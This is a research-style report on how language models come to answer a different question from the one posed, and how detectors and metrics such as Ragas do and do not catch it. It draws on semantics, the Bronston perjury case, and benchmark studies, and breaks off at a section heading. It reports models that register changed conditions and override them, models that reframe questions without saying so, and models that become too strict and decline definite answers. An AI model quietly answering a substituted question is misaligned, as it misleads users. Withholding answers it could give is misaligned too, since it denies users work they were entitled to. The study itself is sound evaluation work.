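# Detecting when a language model answers a different question than the one posed

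## What it means to answer the question asked

A language model's response can be fluent, accurate and on topic but answer a different question from the one asked. Fact-checking will not detect this. Researchers have tried to detect it by guessing the question from the answer, checking the answer against each condition in the question, prompting a second model to judge, and training people to label pairs of questions and answers. Each method assumes some view of what counts as answering a question. Philosophers and linguists have studied this for decades, and they have settled some parts of it and shown that others are a matter of choice.

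Suppose a user gives a model the report of a clinical trial and asks, "Did the drug reduce deaths?" The model replies, "It cut hospital admissions by 20%," which is what the trial found. The reply is true and concerns the right drug and trial. But the user still does not know whether fewer people died, because a drug can keep patients out of hospital without keeping them alive longer.

The *posed question* is the question the user asked, taken literally in context. The *answered question* is the question the response would directly answer, which here is something like "By how much did the drug change hospital admissions?" A response is *responsive* if its answered question matches the posed one, whether or not the response is true. *Question substitution* is a mismatch between the two questions, whatever the cause. The admissions question is also a *neighbour question* of the deaths question,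 meaning it is close in topic and wording but has a different answer.

### Responsive, true, faithful, helpful

Whether a reply is responsive is separate from whether it is true. If deaths did not change, "Yes, it halved them" is false but still answers the question. The admissions reply is true but not responsive.

A famous American perjury case involved a true answer to a question that wasn't asked. In 1966 Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified about his company's bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, holding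 that the perjury statute does not cover an answer that is literally true but unresponsive, even if the witness meant to mislead.

The Court added in a footnote that one has to judge an answer's truth against the question it purports to answer. An unresponsive answer can't be judged this way because it makes no claim about the thing in question. A program that checks a model's response sentence by sentence would also miss this problem, and would have accepted Bronston's answer.

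Faithfulness is another distinct property. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a framework for scoring systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, counts an answer as faithful if a reader could infer its claims from the retrieved text. It scores "answer relevance" separately, without considering factual accuracy. Answer relevance is slightly broader than responsiveness because it also penalises incomplete and redundant answers. If the trial report contains the 20% figure, the admissions reply is faithful but unresponsive. "Yes, deaths fell by a tenth" is responsive but unfaithful if the report contains nothing about deaths, though it might still be true based on another trial.

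Helpfulness is the easiest property to confuse with responsiveness. A bare "No" answers the question about deaths but may do little to help a patient decide whether to take the drug. Conversely, if someone with pain in the chest and left arm asks which painkiller works fastest, the best response is "Call an ambulance," even though it doesn't answer the question.

### Questions as sets of possible answers

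The standard account in formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning, explains a question's meaning in terms of its answers. Hamblin (1973), in *Questions in Montague English*, proposed that a question "sets up a choice-situation between a set of propositions", namely those that count as answers to it. "Who walks?" stands for the set containing the propositions that Mary walks, that John walks, and so on for everybody.

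Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, object that Hamblin gives no clear criterion for which propositions count as answers. Asked who is coming to dinner, one might reply "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming" or "I don't know". Hamblin's theory counts only the first as an answer, and it is hard to see on what grounds. This is a serious gap for a detector, whose task is to separate answers from other replies.

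Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *Studies on the semantics of questions and the pragmatics of answers*, gave a stricter account, in which a question divides all the ways the world could be into groups. Two ways the world could be belong to the same group if the question has the same true and exhaustive answer in both. The groups do not overlap and together cover every possibility, so they form a partition. Each group, or block, is one possible answer.

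The definitions of answerhood then follow. As Groenendijk and Stokhof, in *Questions*, a handbook chapter of 2011, set them out:

- A response is a complete answer if every possibility it leaves open lies inside a single block.
- A response is a partial answer if it rules out at least one block.
- A response that rules out no block is not an answer at all.

The drug example needs only four possibilities:

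| | Deaths fell | Deaths did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions fell by 20% | A | B |
| Admissions did not fall by 20% | C | D |

The question "Did the drug reduce deaths?" divides the table by columns into two blocks, {A, C} for "yes" and {B, D} for "no". The reply "It cut hospital admissions by 20%" rules out C and D, which leaves A and B, one from each block. Both answers are still possible, so the reply is not even a partial answer. "Yes" would be a complete answer because it leaves exactly one block, {A, C}. "Yes, and it cut admissions by 20%" would also be a complete answer, and the added information would rule out C, leaving only A.

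A reply can match the posed question by answering a more specific one. If a user asks whether a drug reduced deaths and the model replies "Deaths fell by 12%," the reply most naturally answers "By how much did the drug change deaths?" Every complete answer to that question also settles whether deaths fell. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's terms, the how-much question *entails* the yes-or-no question, so the reply is responsive. The reverse does not hold, because if the user asks by how much deaths fell, "They did fall" gives only part of what the user wanted.

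A response also answers more than one question. The top row of the table is a block of both "By how much did the drug change admissions?" and "Did the drug cut admissions by 20%?" So a detector should test whether the response settles the posed question, rather than whether one reconstructed question is the same as the posed one.

The partition account has limits, some of which its inventors acknowledge. It assumes that each question has exactly one complete true answer, but someone who asks "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" wants one shop, not a list of them all. Conditional questions are also a problem. If someone asks whether Bill will come if Ann comes, the reply "Ann isn't coming" makes the question moot without resolving it as the asker intended. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, a partition can't mark that difference. A more recent approach, inquisitive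 semantics, doesn't require exhaustive answers and counts any response that resolves the issue. That is probably the better criterion for detection, though it gives the same verdicts on plain yes-or-no questions like the one about deaths.

### Answers that a listener completes

People often answer questions without stating the answer. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how, arguing that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate. He divided this expectation into maxims, including the maxim of relation, "Be relevant." In his example, a driver beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell. The driver assumes the reply is relevant, so he concludes that the passer-by thinks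 this. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way *implicature*.

A model can also answer the deaths question by implication. If it writes "The trial followed thirty healthy volunteers for two days", any reader will infer that the trial cannot be used to answer the question.

But readers will also fill in what the admissions reply leaves out. One reader may reason that a drug with such an effect on admissions presumably saved lives too. Another may reason that deaths did not fall, because the reply would have included that result. The U.S. Supreme Court noticed this kind of inference in Bronston's case. The lawyer may have assumed that Bronston was denying any personal account, because his remark about the company would otherwise have had no point. The maxim of relation thus explains why readers miss bad substitutions as well as why good indirect answers work.

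Whether a reply answers the question depends on what the asker already knows. Groenendijk and Stokhof built this into their 1984 theory by defining answers relative to the questioner's information. Suppose a cardiologist knows that, for this disease, any drug that cuts admissions by a fifth also cuts deaths. That knowledge already rules out possibility B, so the admissions reply leaves only A and is a complete answer for the cardiologist. Groenendijk and Stokhof even hold that "any proposition may answer any question some of the time".

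Substitution is hard to detect from the text alone because a detector seldom has information about what the asker knows. A workable rule is to credit an indirect answer only if the missing step is common knowledge or appears earlier in the conversation.

### Cases that need a rule

Partial answers are harder to classify than the definition suggests. If the user asks which of three doses reduced deaths, there are eight possible answers, from none of the doses to all three. "The high dose did" is consistent with four of them if it means "at least the high dose", but with only one if it means "only the high dose". A detector needs a rule for choosing between these readings, and another for deciding whether a partial answer passes, fails or gets partial credit.

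The definition allows no merely partial answers to yes-or-no questions, because there are only two blocks and ruling out one leaves a complete answer. Groenendijk and Stokhof found this unsatisfactory, since a reply can help without ruling out either block. For example, "If the drug reduced severe cases, it reduced deaths" rules out neither yes nor no, but it helps because the user can then ask about severe cases. They called such replies indirect answers and tried to define them as replies that tie the original question more closely to another one. Any informative statement would meet that condition, so they added a further condition about what the asker believes other people know. They did not fully formalize this second condition, so their account does not provide a ready-made test for a detector.

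Extra information is a milder problem. When two replies rule out the same possible answers, Groenendijk and Stokhof prefer the one with less information that the question did not ask for. Grice was less sure that saying too much is a fault. He thought it might only waste time, though he allowed that hearers may look for a point in the extra information. Under the definition of responsiveness used here, a response that contains the answer is responsive even if it also contains extra information. A detector still needs an explicit rule for such cases, because a long response can contain one sentence that answers the question posed and nine that answer related questions.

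Some questions are ambiguous. "Did the drug reduce deaths?" may refer to deaths from the disease or deaths from any cause, and a trial can show a fall in one without a fall in the other. A model that picks any reading the context leaves open has answered the question, but a detector that accepts only one reading will wrongly flag answers based on another. Bronston's lawyers made a similar argument, that the crucial question was imprecise. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged some doubt on the point and decided the case on other grounds.

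Other questions rest on a false presupposition. A presupposition of a question is a statement that has to be true for the question to have a true answer. "Why did the drug reduce deaths?" presupposes that the drug reduced deaths. If it did not, the right reply is to say so, but most theorists do not count that denial as a direct answer. A detector that accepts only direct answers will therefore penalize the only correct response. It needs an exception for corrections that are clear enough for the reader to find, since language models "respond to factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively", according to the subtitle of *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026).

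Finally, the literal wording may differ from what the asker needs. Context often makes the need clear, as when someone asks "Can you tell me whether the drug reduced deaths?" and wants the result. But suppose the trial was too small to detect any change in deaths, and the user needs evidence from larger trials. Developers want their models to notice such needs. OpenAI, for example, asks its models to work to understand the user's goals and to clarify assumptions. A model that states what the small trial found and then discusses the larger ones is responsive and helpful, but one that discusses only the larger trials has answered a different question, though perhaps a better one. The rule in this report is to check the response against the posed question and assess helpfulness separately, so a detector will sometimes flag a reply that the user was glad to get.

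### Tools and measures

A *requirement* is one condition that a response must meet to answer the question. The question about deaths requires a response to cover this drug, deaths, and whether they fell. The reply about admissions covers the right drug and reports a fall, but it misses one requirement because the fall is in admissions rather than deaths.

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score a response or compare several. A *reward model* also assigns responses numerical scores, but it learns to do so from data showing which responses people or other models preferred.

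An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

*Fleiss' kappa* measures how much several annotators agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If pairs of annotators agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

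*Macro-F1* measures how well a classifier assigns labels. For each label, F1 combines precision (of the items given the label, the share that should have it) with recall (of the items that should have the label, the share that get it). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones, which matters when substitutions are rare. If 90 of 100 responses are responsive, a classifier that labels everything responsive is 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.47.

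### Misunderstanding and reframing

The discussion so far applies regardless of why the model answered a different question. In a *misunderstanding*, the model represented the posed question incorrectly, for instance by treating "deaths" as if it meant bad outcomes in general. In *deliberate reframing*, the model represented the posed question correctly but answered another one.

Reframing can be open or undisclosed. "The trial did not report deaths, but the drug cut hospital admissions by 20%" is open because the user learns that the question has changed and why. Without the first clause, the reframing is undisclosed. Grice drew much the same distinction between a speaker who opts out by making it plain that he will not cooperate ("my lips are sealed") and one who quietly violates a maxim and is therefore liable to mislead. *Evasion*, a common term in research on political interviews, means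 a response that withholds what the questioner asked for. In the datasets from that research, the term describes only the form of an answer, not the motive behind it.

Readers can see open reframing in the text, but they may not be able to tell undisclosed reframing from misunderstanding, since both can produce the same sentence. The judges in Bronston's case disagreed about how much they could infer from his words. In *United States v. Bronston*, the appeals court inferred from the phrase "the company" that he had understood the question to be about himself, because otherwise he would have had no reason to distinguish the company from himself. The U.S. Supreme Court did not want juries guessing whether a true but unresponsive answer was meant to mislead. It observed that even earnest witnesses sometimes fail to understand a question, or read too much or too little into it.

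## How models come to answer another question

Most of the evidence on question substitution comes from tests built to provoke it. Researchers change a detail in a famous puzzle, or give a model a document that is on topic but lacks the answer. Substitution can also result from a developer's policy, when a model responds to a sensitive request with safer information on the same subject. Readers can infer more about the cause from the text of a reply in some of these cases than in others.

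### A familiar question replaces an altered one

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still replies "Friday is the horse's name" has answered the original riddle instead of the one posed.

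In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 pairs like this one and gave each riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On average, they got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped least and averaged 91% over both kinds, while Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two that dropped most.

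The altered riddles are not harder in themselves. A hundred adults who tried the same set solved 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the study excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the people could not rely on a remembered solution.

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that was no longer there, rather than making an ordinary mistake. These errors made up about 45% of all their answers to those riddles. To test memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail the altered version. This is good evidence, unavailable from the replies alone, that the remembered riddle caused many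 of the errors.

The same thing happens with the Monty Hall problem. In the standard version, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining one. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a variant in which the right answer is reversed, and several models still recommended switching.

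### Why the final answer is not enough

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, most at elementary-school level. Each pair has an original and an altered version. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

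Suppose a model replies "2.3 hours" to the altered version. On its own, this looks like a wrong answer to the question posed. The substitution is visible only if the model shows its working, for example if it writes that the cars approach each other at 130 km/h. Without that working, a detector must compare the reply with the correct answer to the original problem. This is easy in an experiment but much harder when a user asks something new. A similar difficulty arises in research mathematics, where a model can produce a sound proof that solves a different problem from the one set.

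Scores in this test fell by an average of 52 percentage points across all the models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the original problems and 22.7% on the altered ones, and OpenAI's o1 went from 86.1% to 29.9%. Not all of this drop is due to substitution, because the annotators deliberately chose originals that leading models could solve, which favours a large gap, and 32 of the text problems have no solution, which is a separate difficulty.

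A model may also change a question because it assumes the user made a mistake, which is sensible when someone asks when two cars driving apart will meet, since that is probably a slip. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average gap shrank only from 52 points to 47. Some models gained more, such as o1, which rose from 29.9% to 41.0% on the altered problems. But with the same instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 81.9% to 44.4% on the *original* problems, and models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they would question the definition of fairness and decline to give a definite answer.

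Correcting supposed typos explains some of the errors, but probably not most of them. The test can't entirely rule it out as the cause of the rest, because a model might also disbelieve the assurance. One model did something similar when a puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model took the statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

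### Noticing the change and answering the original anyway

That example comes from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025). They altered 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles, and tried to separate models that missed the alteration from models that registered it and went wrong later. Another of their puzzles adapts the problem in which rabbits multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence, but makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as *temporarily* infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

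To measure this, Jang and colleagues had an LLM judge read the first 15 paragraphs of a model's reasoning, along with the question and the correct solution. The judge decided whether the reasoning reflected the conditions in the question. The researchers then calculated accuracy over only those runs that passed:

accuracy after registering = (runs that registered the conditions and were correct) / (runs that registered the conditions)

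The results on the altered puzzles for three models, with extended reasoning switched off and on, were as follows.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Registered the conditions | Correct, of those that registered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 84.2% | 74.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 96.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 89.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 79.7% | 65.9% | 52.8% |
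| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 94.1% | 70.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 94.1% | 69.4% | 65.6% |

With extended reasoning on, Qwen3-32B registered the conditions more often but answered correctly far less often. It registered the conditions and still answered wrongly in about 59% of all its runs, compared with about 22% without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such effect, so long reasoning doesn't always make answers worse.

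The experiment establishes that many of the failures happen after the model has taken in the changed wording. A detector that only checked whether the model had repeated the question accurately would miss them. Jang and colleagues also conclude that these models fully understand the conditions and override them, which is stronger than the evidence allows. A run passes the judge's test if the conditions appear in even part of the early reasoning, and a model can repeat a condition without interpreting it correctly. In the rabbit example, the model saw the word "permanently", but it may have either overridden the word or misunderstood what the user meant by it.

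The researchers also traced when a model's reasoning shifted toward the familiar solution. They used the cosine similarity of embeddings to compare each paragraph of the reasoning with solutions to the original and altered problems, then calculated the share of paragraphs closer to the original problem's solution. Accuracy hardly changed until that share reached about 40%, then fell steeply. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the share grew as the reasoning went on.

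Cutting the reasoning short can reduce this problem, but it can also make the model worse on unaltered questions. With a tight limit, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the unaltered problems.

### Everyday questions

The familiar question doesn't have to be a famous puzzle. Suppose a user wants to get a car washed, lives 50 metres from the car wash, and asks whether to drive or walk. The user has to drive, because the car must be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that both recommend walking. One explains that driving such a short distance is inefficient. The other says the question is trickier than it sounds but still recommends walking, except for people who have difficulty walking. This would be sensible advice if the question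 were "How should I travel 50 metres?" As with the cars, the reasons reveal the substitution, since "walk" on its own shows only that the answer is wrong.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) looked for the cause by varying the prompt. Six of its seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car-wash question. The study then varied the distance and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop. The preference for walking depended on distance in much the same way for both trips, whereas a model reasoning from the need to bring the car would answer "drive" at any distance. Mentioning the car wash only shifted every model somewhat towards driving. This was true even of GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that correctly preferred driving in all six phrasings, so a correct answer does not prove that the model took proper account of the question.

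Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how often a model answers correctly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with each of six prompts. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. When the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before deciding, it was right 85% of the time. Supplying facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%. Evidently the model could work out that the car had to come along, but it did not do so unprompted. It remains unclear whether the model at first misread the user's goal or understood the goal but failed to use it.

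Stronger models do better on questions of this kind, though not uniformly. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions sorted by the type of mistake they invite, reports scores of 0% for GPT-4o Mini and 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 on questions with unstated physical constraints. On questions that exploit a default assumption, scores ranged from 7% for GPT-4o Mini to 87% for Claude Opus with extended reasoning. That last result is a reason not to generalise from the 2025 Qwen3-32B figures. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests, and scores already vary so widely between models tested in the same month that a single rate for language models in general means little.

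### Altered medical questions

Familiar patterns may mislead a model in medicine, since unusual patients often resemble common ones. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient who has no brain is taking an anticoagulant, a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o reasoned that the patient might have such a bleed, which would be a reasonable concern for an ordinary patient on the same drug. The right choice was to ask for more of the patient's history.

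The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% of the questions right, while five physicians averaged 66%. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The questions have no unaltered counterparts, so one can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the misleading cue. Some errors had another cause. For example, when asked about a blood pressure reading involving an amputated limb, o1 invented a cuff that measures blood pressure on the forehead.

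*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on paired versions of 68 questions from a standard medical benchmark. The second version replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now correct. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini, and from 80.9% to 42.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

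These figures measure something different from the evidence on altered puzzles, because the question about the patient stayed the same and only the list of options changed. The original answer was no longer on the list, so a model that recalled it could not have chosen it. The drop shows that the models relied on familiar options, but it does not show that they answered another question.

### The document lacks the answer

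Systems that answer from retrieved documents tend to select those that resemble the question, but a document can closely resemble a question without answering it.

Peng, Nian and colleagues (2024) studied this with 2,000 news articles in *ELOQ*, a dataset also known as ScopeQA. One article reports that the American football player Justin Jefferson has recovered from an injury and will play that week. The question is how his catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to draft him in 2020, which the article never mentions. A model might reply, "Jefferson is the Vikings' primary target when healthy," which is faithful to the article but answers a different question, "How important is Jefferson to the Vikings?"

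To produce many such questions, the researchers had a language model list the claims in an article. They then hid some of the claims and asked the model to guess them without seeing the article. Wrong guesses tend to be plausible statements on the right topic, and the model turned the guesses that the article didn't support into questions. For about half of the questions, search programs ranked the article that inspired the question first among all 2,000 articles, even though it didn't contain the answer.

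A model passed the test if it made clear that the article did not answer the question. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 passed 13.9% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B passed 71.0% of the time. Two worked examples in the prompt raised these rates to 62.4% and 82.0%. Llama 3.3 70B reached 92.0% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Peng and colleagues credit the larger models' ability to reason, but much of the gain may come from another instruction in the same prompt, which told the model to say so explicitly if the document could not answer the question.

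These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 or earlier. They also combine question substitution with another error, because the scoring rule failed any reply that attempted an answer. Some replies addressed the question but invented a reason for the draft decision, while others substituted a true remark about Jefferson's injury. FAITHQA, a benchmark that checks an answer against each condition in the question, also includes tests with missing documents.

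When the document is available, a reader can usually trace a substituted answer to a matching passage, but can't see whether the model detected the gap. Peng and colleagues found a hint that some models might. They trained small classifiers on the internal activity of three models, and these classifiers detected unanswerable questions more accurately than the models did when asked directly. The necessary information was therefore present inside the models, but this doesn't show whether they use it when writing a reply. There is also evidence of models identifying a question as unanswerable and answering it anyway.

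### Safer information on a sensitive subject

Suppose a user asks, "How much of this drug would kill an adult?" and the model replies with the maximum recommended dose and advice to call a poison centre if anyone has taken more. The model has answered a related question, "How much of this drug can an adult safely take?", and the developer may well want it to do so.

OpenAI made this kind of reply an explicit aim with GPT-5, released in August 2025, under the name *safe completions*. Earlier training had pushed models either to comply fully or to refuse. Under the newer approach, a model may answer part of a question or answer only in general terms, and when it refuses, it should say why and offer a safe alternative. A model that refuses in this way makes it clear that it is answering a different question, as in "I can't give a lethal dose, but the maximum recommended dose is..." Without the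 first clause, a worried or hurried reader could mistake the recommended maximum for the dose at which the drug becomes dangerous.

Models can also do this with political questions. A model asked whether a government jailed a particular journalist for criticising it might describe the country's press laws and not mention the journalist. Counting refusals would not detect this because the reply is not a refusal, and everything in it may be accurate. A useful measurement has to record whether the reply answers the question and, if it doesn't, whether it acknowledges that.

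A response that names the posed question and openly declines it is better evidence of the cause than anything in the altered puzzles. It is weaker evidence of why the model declined, because the stated reason may not be the real one. Without such a statement, the sensitive subject suggests that a policy is the cause, but the model may also have lacked the information or misread the request. Asking a question of the same form about a harmless subject can help narrow this down. If the model names the journalist's employer but turns to press law when asked about the arrest, it is less likely that it simply missed whom the question was about. Missing information about the arrest would still produce the same pattern.

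## Guessing the question back from the answer

If a reply answers a question, someone who sees only the reply should be able to work out what the question was. From "The drug did not reduce deaths", a reader would infer the question "Did the drug reduce deaths?", but from "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%", they would infer a question about admissions. A detector based on this idea is attractive because it doesn't need to know the correct answer. It only has to infer a question from the reply and compare it with the one posed, whereas catching a model that recites the solution to a famous puzzle requires knowing the puzzle.

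Guessing the question back from the answer can mislead in both directions. A bare "No" fully answers "Did the drug reduce deaths?", but nobody could recover the question from it. "The report does not say whether the drug reduced deaths" repeats the question almost word for word but leaves it unanswered.

### The Ragas score

Ragas, the framework for scoring systems that retrieve documents, turned the idea into a number called answer relevance. In the version that Es and colleagues published in 2023, a language model receives the answer without the question, along with the instruction "Generate a question for the given answer." It does this n times. An embedding model then embeds the posed question and the generated ones, and the program averages the cosine similarities:

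answer relevance = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + sim(q, q₂) + … + sim(q, qₙ)]

Here q is the posed question, q₁ to qₙ are the generated ones, and sim is cosine similarity. Ragas sets n to 3 by default, according to its documentation page *Response Relevancy*. In the page's example, a user asks where France is and what its capital is. From the answer "France is in western Europe", the model generates three questions about location and none about the capital, which lowers the score. Even a direct answer rarely scores 1, because the model words its questions differently from the user. For example, when a user asks when the first Super Bowl took place, an answer that simply states the date scores 0.917.

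Now take the question "Did the drug reduce deaths?" and three possible replies. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Reply | Questions a model might generate | Similarity to the posed question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug did not reduce deaths." | Did the drug reduce deaths? / What effect did the drug have on deaths? / Did the drug save lives? | 1.00, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.95 |
| "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%." | Did the drug reduce hospital admissions? / By how much did the drug cut admissions? / What effect did the drug have on admissions? | 0.84, 0.80, 0.76 | 0.80 |
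| "No. Over two years, 4% of patients died in each group." | Did the two groups differ in deaths? / What share of patients died in each group? / How long did the trial last? | 0.81, 0.74, 0.58 | 0.71 |

The reply about admissions scores 0.80 although it answers a neighbour question. An embedding summarises a whole sentence, and the two questions share the drug, the direction of the change and the medical setting, differing in only one noun. That noun determines which replies count as answers, but it only partly determines the similarity score.

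The third reply answers the posed question but scores lowest, because the model writes questions about the reply's extra facts. This is partly by design, since Es and colleagues wanted redundant information to lower the score. A low score can therefore indicate either a substituted question or a thorough answer. Real embeddings would give different scores and might rank these three replies better, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

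### What happens to "I don't know"

Under the formula alone, the answer "The report does not say whether the drug reduced deaths" would score close to 1, since any competent model would guess the question from it. Ragas later added a rule that prevents this. According to AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation that copies the Ragas prompt, the model flags noncommittal replies as it generates the questions. If it flags the reply every time, the program sets the score to 0. The Ragas prompt treats "I don't know" as noncommittal.

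Ragas can rank an honest "I don't know" below a reply that answers a different question. Suppose the trial never recorded deaths. "I don't know" scores 0, while the reply about admissions, which changes the question without saying so, still scores 0.80. The low score is fair if the aim is to measure responsiveness, because "I don't know" rules out no possible answer. But Ragas is also likely to give its lowest scores to the replies that passed Peng and colleagues' test by making clear that the article lacked the answer. A developer who chose between two systems on this score alone could pick the one that substitutes questions more often.

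The result is harder to predict when an answer openly reframes the question. "The trial did not report deaths, but the drug cut hospital admissions by 20%" combines an admission of ignorance with a definite claim. Under the rule documented by AutoRAG-Research, the ordinary average applies if even one of the three generations is unflagged.

### The WikiEval test

Es and colleagues checked their score against human judgement with WikiEval, a dataset they built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page's introduction and answered it from that text. To get a worse answer for comparison, they told ChatGPT to answer the same question "in an incomplete manner." Two annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair. The annotators agreed in about 90% of cases and settled the others by discussion.

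Ragas gave the higher score to the annotators' choice 78% of the time. ChatGPT matched the annotators 52% of the time when Es and colleagues had it score each answer from 0 to 10, with ties broken at random, and 40% of the time when they had it pick the better answer directly. Guessing would give 50%, so neither alternative showed any sign of working. With only 50 pairs, the Ragas figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Es and colleagues attribute most of Ragas's misses to the small differences between the two answers.

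This tested for incompleteness, which is a different fault from substitution. An incomplete answer about deaths might omit a number or a date, but it would not report admissions instead. WikiEval therefore doesn't show how Ragas would treat a complete, confident answer to a neighbour question.

The comparison may also be flawed. The prompt for the incomplete answers contained the question but no Wikipedia text, and the events were too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data. Some of those answers may have been poor because the model lacked the facts, which would make them easier to tell apart from the others.

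The test used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so its failure to judge answers directly doesn't show how well current models would do. Even then, *ARES* (2023) trained a separate model to judge answer relevance and was more accurate than Ragas by an average of 14.4 percentage points on tests drawn from six existing datasets.

### A score without a fixed scale

WikiEval only required Ragas to rank two answers. A detector usually sees one answer, so it needs a threshold for passing. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, found that setting a general threshold is probably not feasible. They ran Ragas on 715 questions about telecommunications standards and inspected its intermediate steps. Some of the generated questions were incorrect and others were trivial paraphrases, but the researchers mainly objected to treating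 cosine similarity as an absolute measure, because many embedding models give high similarities even to unrelated sentences.

In their own results, the mean score for answers based on the right passage ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 across set-ups. When the same language model wrote and scored the answers, the mean was 0.55 with one embedding model and 0.90 with another. A threshold of 0.7 would pass almost every answer in the highest-scoring set-up and almost none in the lowest.

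Within each set-up, the mean answer relevance score differed by at most 0.05 between answers based on the right passage and answers based on a wrong one. A separate score for factual correctness fell much further, for example from 0.77 to 0.24. This is only limited evidence against Ragas, because a model given the wrong passage can still answer the posed question with the wrong facts, and answer relevance is designed to ignore factual errors. Still, one would expect wrong passages to cause some substitution, so such a small difference suggests the score may miss it.

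In *ragR*, a more recent comparison with human judgement, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) reimplemented Ragas in the programming language R and used GPT-4o-mini to answer 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Two people rated each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for relevance, and the researchers rounded the Ragas scores to the same scale. The ratings matched exactly for 80% to 90% of answers, depending on the document, which Rehman and colleagues describe as strong agreement.

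However, both people gave full marks to every answer about the textbook and the policy brief. A program that always printed "1" would have matched them on all 60 of those answers, and Ragas did not. The human ratings varied only on the questions about *Alice*. There, weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes near misses less, was −0.066, slightly worse than chance. The few answers that people marked down were not the ones that Ragas marked down. With so few poor answers, this is weak evidence that the score fails, but it is no evidence that the score can find an unresponsive reply. Rehman and colleagues had also left out questions that the documents couldn't answer, where substitution is most likely, because the rule about noncommittal replies would have dominated the results.

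### Ranking against other questions

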